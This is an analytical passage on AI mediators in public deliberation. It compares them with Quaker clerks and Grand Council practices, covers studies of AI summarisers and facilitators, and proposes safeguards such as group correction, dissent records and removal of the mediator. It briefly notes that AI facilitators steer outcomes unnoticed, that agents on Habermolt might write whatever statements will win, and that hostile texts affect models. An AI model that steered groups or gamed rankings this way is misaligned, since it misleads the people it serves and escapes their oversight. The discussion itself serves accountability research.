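*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the comments it used. After using it, 46% of the 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle agreed that local government heard their voice, up from 28% before. Their belief that public comments influence the council's decisions did not rise. The participants evidently distinguished between being heard and having influence, but a council might advertise only the first result.

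Steering can also go unnoticed when participants are satisfied. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, people preferred having a facilitator even though facilitators shifted the shares some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points.

### One clerk for thousands of meetings

Like a Quaker clerk, an AI mediator proposes wording for what a group has concluded, and people must make an effort to change that wording. But Quakers know their clerk, can watch the minute being written and can object before the meeting accepts it. They also replace the clerk after a few years. Most people who use an AI mediator have no say in who supplies it or when it is changed.

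The number of groups matters even more. Suppose 1,000 groups each face an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If each has its own clerk, and the clerks lean in different directions, their biases will roughly cancel and about 500 groups will say yes. If one AI mediator serves them all and raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 55%, about 550 will. No group could detect this bias from its own decision, but someone who saw all the results and knew what similar groups decided without the AI probably could. Chance alone would produce 550 or more yeses only about once in a thousand times.

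Human biases do not always cancel out either. For instance, if professionals tend to become the weighty Friends in Quaker meetings, similar opinions may carry extra weight in many meetings.

Using several suppliers would help less than one might hope. All 18 summarisers underrepresented people who saw themselves as a minority. In Gudiño-Rosero's tests, hostile texts that suited right-wing unionist parties worked better on nearly every model than those that suited left-wing pro-independence parties. On Habermolt, opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere were as similar to one another as those from the site's own agents. Companies train their models on much of the same writing, so a group that changes supplier may keep the same bias.

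There is also a good case for AI mediators, which have no friends in the meeting, no reputation to protect and no job that depends on the result. Tessler and colleagues report that people in the Habermas Machine experiments judged the AI's statements more impartial than those by human mediators, who were ordinary participants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that language models can translate, simplify technical language and help people express positions they struggle to put into words, at little extra cost per person. That would reduce the advantage of confident speakers and people who know the procedure. The paper also acknowledges that minority views are often underrepresented in training data and summaries.

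An auditor can test an AI mediator in ways that are impossible with a human clerk, for example by quickly rerunning the same meeting with the speakers in a different order. This works only if the operator has kept the inputs and settings and the supplier has not replaced the model. An AI mediator with secret settings may be harder to hold to account than a domineering chairman, whose behaviour everyone can see.

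### Safeguards from the traditions

| Safeguard | Human example | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The group corrects the text before it counts | Quaker minutes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Someone restates a view until its owner is satisfied | Restating earlier speakers' reasons at the Grand Council | Only in part |
| The record includes dissent | Quaker minutes, minority reports | Only in part |
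| Different people draft and confirm | The Grand Council's benches | Yes, but only with AI judges |
| The group can remove the mediator | Clan mothers, fixed terms for clerks | Apparently not |
| Hurried decisions expire | Kahnawà:ke's urgent laws | Apparently not |

Correction works best when the procedure asks everyone for it, as the Habermas Machine's did. Habermolt made it optional, and few users offered any. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends that a random selection of participants review a draft first. The whole group would then vote on the revised draft, and the vote would count only if enough people took part. If software flags a contribution as suspicious, its author should be able to appeal. That seems essential, because whoever controls a filter that silently deletes opinions could easily use it to capture the outcome.

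Restating a view is harder to copy. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people how the system thinks they would vote and letting them correct it, but have not tested this. Another approach could build on the reconstruction method that Cunningham and colleagues used. After writing a summary, the system could work out from that text alone what each person appears to think, and send it to them. Someone who received a blank page or the wrong opinion would know that the summary had omitted or misrepresented their view. In a check on 30 speakers, human reviewers found that the software extracted a speaker's position from a summary correctly 96% of the time, so the idea looks practical.

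An AI mediator has to detect dissent before it can record it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that asking a model to work out how common each opinion is before it writes can improve coverage of minority views. This works less reliably with small models. Citations like VoicesView's let readers check what a summary includes, but don't help them find what it left out. A list of unused contributions would help dissenters more, and software could easily produce one.

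Low and colleagues tried separating drafting from choosing among AI agents. On Habermolt, agents both write statements and rank them, so they might write whatever will win. The researchers compared this with a method in which one model wrote 15 statements and the agents only ranked them. Two AI judges preferred the result to a single model's text in 24% and 36% of comparisons, against 62% and 93% for Habermolt's usual method. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the usual method had weeks to develop its statements. It also measured only how well the texts represented users. Separating the roles might still make a system harder to capture, even if the texts are slightly worse.

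Letting decisions expire could be cheap with AI, because an organiser can reopen a question without hiring a hall. A decision should end automatically unless the group renews it, which would avoid the weakness in Kahnawà:ke's rule. Early reruns also need a limit, or a sponsor could keep reopening a question until it got the answer it wanted.

The power to remove a mediator protects a group only if the group holds it. Clan mothers belong to the same clans as the chiefs they depose, whereas in 1924 an outside government removed a whole council for its own reasons. If only the sponsor can replace an AI mediator, the sponsor can remove one that reports unwelcome opinions. The group also needs a fallback, such as a member who can run the meeting and write up its conclusions. Chwalisz and colleagues fear that people will lose skills, including facilitation, if AI does the work for them. A group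 that can no longer facilitate its own meetings will find its mediator very hard to dismiss.
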